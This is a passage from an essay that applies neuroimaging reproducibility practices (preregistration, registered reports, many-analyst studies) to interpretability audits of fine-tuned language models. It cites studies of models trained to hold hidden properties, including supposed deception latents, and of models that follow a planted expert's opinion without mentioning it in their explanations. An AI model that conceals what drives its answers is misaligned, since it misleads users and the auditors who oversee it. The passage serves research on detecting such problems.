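Neuroscientists have tried several ways to make such checks routine. The simplest is a list of what a paper must describe. *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* (Poldrack, Fletcher and colleagues, 2008) provided a checklist, and the *OHBM COBIDAS Report* (2016), from the Organization for Human Brain Mapping, itemises what to report, from experimental design to data sharing. *Reproducible brain PET data analysis* cites a review of 160 fMRI papers in which 85 percent clearly described the study design and 77 percent the correction for head movement. Those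 papers date from 2004 to 2019, but most appeared before the 2016 lists, so they can't show that the lists changed anything. A complete description also doesn't make an analysis sound, and only lets a careful reader notice if it is circular.

In preregistration, researchers deposit a dated plan of their hypotheses and methods before they collect data. Some plans are too vague to constrain the analysis. *A systematic review of fMRI neurofeedback reporting and effects in clinical populations* covers 62 studies in which patients tried to control their own brain activity. Ten were preregistered, and none of their plans described the statistics in detail. Researchers also depart from their plans, and The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that only 15 of 92 preregistered studies fully followed theirs. In psychology, according to *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024),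 the departures mainly involve data collection, statistical models and rules for excluding data, all of which can change whether a result is significant.

Rubin (2024) argues in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper’s Philosophy* that once researchers are allowed to deviate from the plan, preregistration no longer helps readers judge how severely a study tested its hypothesis. That seems too strong, because readers need the plan to know that a deviation occurred, though they still have to work out whether it favoured the result.

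The effect of preregistration on published results is also uncertain. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. They did not find a lower share of positive results in the preregistered studies, although they had expected to and earlier research had reported one.

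Registered reports are a stricter format, in which a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing the study before anyone collects data. The journal *Cortex* introduced them in 2013, and *Practical routes to preregistration* reports that over 300 journals now offer them. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 standard psychology papers and 71 registered reports, and found that the results supported it in 96 percent of the standard papers and 44 percent of the registered reports.

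Those studies were not randomly assigned to a format, and researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt. Still, the gap is very large, and the comparison of 193 pairs found no such gap for preregistration alone. The journal's commitment to publish probably matters more than the preregistered plan.

The Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study (NARPS) tested how much results depend on the choice of analysis. Its public dataset, described in *fMRI data of mixed gambles*, contains brain scans of 108 people making decisions about gambles. Seventy teams used it to test the same nine hypotheses, and no two teams analysed it in the same way. For each of five hypotheses, between 21 and 37 percent of the teams reported a significant result.

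Many of the NARPS teams had strongly correlated brain maps before they applied their thresholds. *Go Figure* objects that people often overlook this half of the findings and cite NARPS simply as evidence that fMRI results vary. If one team's map has a value of 3.0 at some location, another's has 3.2 and the threshold is 3.1, the teams will give opposite answers even though they found almost the same thing. To show this agreement, teams have to publish their full maps rather than only the significant regions.

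However, teams can agree and still be wrong. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* describes a similar exercise using fNIRS, which measures blood oxygen with light. At least 80 percent of the 38 teams agreed on five of the seven hypotheses about groups of people, but teams mostly rejected some hypotheses that the organisers had expected to be true.

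### What carries over to language models

Sharing is easier and more informative with models than with brains. Any number of teams can get identical copies of two models and repeat another team's intervention exactly. Publishing the change in every latent, not just the top twenty, is the equivalent of publishing a full brain map.

A many-analyst study of fine-tuning could also measure how often teams reach the right answer. NARPS could not, because nobody knew which of its nine hypotheses about the brain were true. Organisers who train a model organism know what they taught it, so they could score the teams on accuracy. They could also include a control fine-tune without the hidden property and count how many teams reported finding it there.

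Preregistration is less convincing for models than for brain imaging. An imaging plan usually predates months of scanning, whereas a researcher who already has both models can run the whole analysis in an afternoon and write the plan the next day. One remedy is to register the analysis code before training the test models, so that the data can't have influenced the plan. Another is to have somebody else hold the test prompts or models. Registered reports would especially suit expensive control fine-tunes, since reviewers could point out a missing control before anyone paid for the training. But peer review is slow, and the model may be out of date by the time the journal approves the plan.

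Small samples are a bigger problem in fine-tuning studies than in brain imaging. NARPS had 108 participants, while many fine-tuning studies have a single training run. Testing that run on more prompts doesn't make up for the missing runs, just as scanning one person 108 times wouldn't replace scanning 108 people.

### Current proposals

Ciaperoni and colleagues propose ten requirements for explaining why a model's behaviour changed. The requirements include matched measurements, results that hold across seeds and paraphrases, intervention tests, and a "placebo" (a matched control fine-tune). They want companies to make this comparison before releasing major updates and regulators to require a report on it.

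One study shows the value of a placebo. It fine-tuned chat models on harmful medical advice and, as a placebo, trained controls with identical settings on correct advice. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model recommended urgent care on 29 percent of 93 urgent medical questions. Training on harmful advice lowered this rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.6 to 29 percentage points. For the placebo, the interval ran from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 18.3. Because the two intervals don't overlap, the content of the advice evidently mattered.

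Replacing the harmful model's activations at the third-to-last layer with the starting model's also raised the rate by 11.8 points. The same edit to the placebo model had no significant effect, and neither did an edit to an early layer of the harmful model. This is good evidence that the edit reverses something specific to the harmful training. It is weaker evidence of where the change is located, because only two layers follow the edited one and the edit may override most of what the earlier layers did.

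Other parts of the demonstration fall short of the ten requirements. Ciaperoni and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on 400 prompts, then used the same prompts to find the latents that changed most and to label them. They compared only the starting model and the harmful model, so some of the latents may reflect what any medical fine-tuning changes. In one larger model, editing the layer that their similarity measure had picked produced garbled answers, so they used another layer.

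*What Would Falsify It* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) rules out choosing a layer by the outcome of the intervention. The study concerns how models explain their answers. When a prompt says that an expert favours a certain wrong option, models often choose that option but rarely mention the expert in their explanations. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanation still responds to the expert's opinion. The protocol divided the questions into a development set for building the method, a selection set for fixing the remaining choices, and a test set for a single analysis under rules written in advance. An early method failed during development, and the protocol allowed a replacement, which it would not have done after a failure on the test set.

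In the model with the largest effect, a direction fitted to the expert's choice explained 95 percent of the relevant variation in activations on held-out questions. Editing activations along this direction affected the explanation more than editing along a random direction with similar geometry, a result many researchers would have accepted as success. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, above the rules' limit of 50 percent. Eftekharizadeh concluded only that the influence was "not established", because the opinion might affect the explanation by a route the experiment did not test.

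Eftekharizadeh tested a fourth model after the other three had failed, and it passed on one measure. The edits along the real and scrambled directions differed in size, which could explain the result. Testing more models also makes a chance pass more likely, even under fixed rules.

Barez and colleagues offer a broader framework for judging explanations of a model's internals. Its criteria include whether the explanation's importance scores match the measured effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, and whether it is stable. They also include whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour, and whether the explanation helps people predict or repair the model. Researchers should choose their baselines before applying a method and report all results, including failures.

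Some of these scores depend partly on researchers' choices. Specificity is the size of an intervention's effect on the target behaviour, divided by the total size of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If the effect is 0.3 on the target and 0.1 on one control, specificity is 0.75. With three such controls it is 0.5, so researchers should fix the list of controls in advance. The recommended baselines, such as random directions and single neurons, also don't include the starting model, so a study of fine-tuning could do well on all of these scores and still attribute to training something that was already there.

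### Exploration, cost and usefulness

Preregistration does not restrict exploration, so researchers can still look around inside a model before deciding what to test. *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging* explains that preregistration applies only to tests of specific predictions, and registered reports let researchers add unplanned analyses at the end. The format doesn't seem to make research less original either. In a study described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 standard papers, and judged the registered reports much more rigorous and no less novel or creative.

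The group with the cake model could therefore have searched by any method and published twenty *candidate* latents. Publishing candidates is useful only if somebody later tests them, and there is often little reward for testing. Meanwhile, other papers may cite the provisional labels as findings.

Cost is a more serious objection. Eight extra fine-tunes of a frontier model could be unaffordable, and Barez and colleagues concede that their full evaluation may be too expensive for large-scale studies. But most of the controls in the table need no further training, and these are enough to correct the estimated size of a change, test a label and check a claim of novelty. To test a claim about the cause, developers can use saved checkpoints as controls, if they have them, or repeat the experiment on a smaller model. Researchers who can do neither should make a weaker claim.

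That advice is sound but may leave a developer without the answer it needs. To remove a harmful behaviour by changing the training data, the developer has to know which data caused it, and a small model may respond to the data differently from a large one. Outside auditors are in a worse position because, as Ciaperoni and colleagues point out, the placebo comparison requires an additional model, so auditors depend on what the developer is willing to provide.

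A false explanation can lead to a bad repair, which matters even to auditors who care more about finding problems than about whether an explanation is true. A developer who believed that the twenty latents represent deception might suppress them all. The cake model would probably still recommend 450°F in many of its answers, and its advice on other recipes could get worse, because eleven of the latents represent recipes in general.

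This reply doesn't apply to a tool used only to decide which models need closer examination. A mislabelled latent would be useful for this if it rose in most models with a hidden problem and in few others. But to measure those rates, researchers need realistic models with and without known problems. The most realistic ones so far are the small integrated organisms, so the rates for large models with dangerous behaviours remain unknown.
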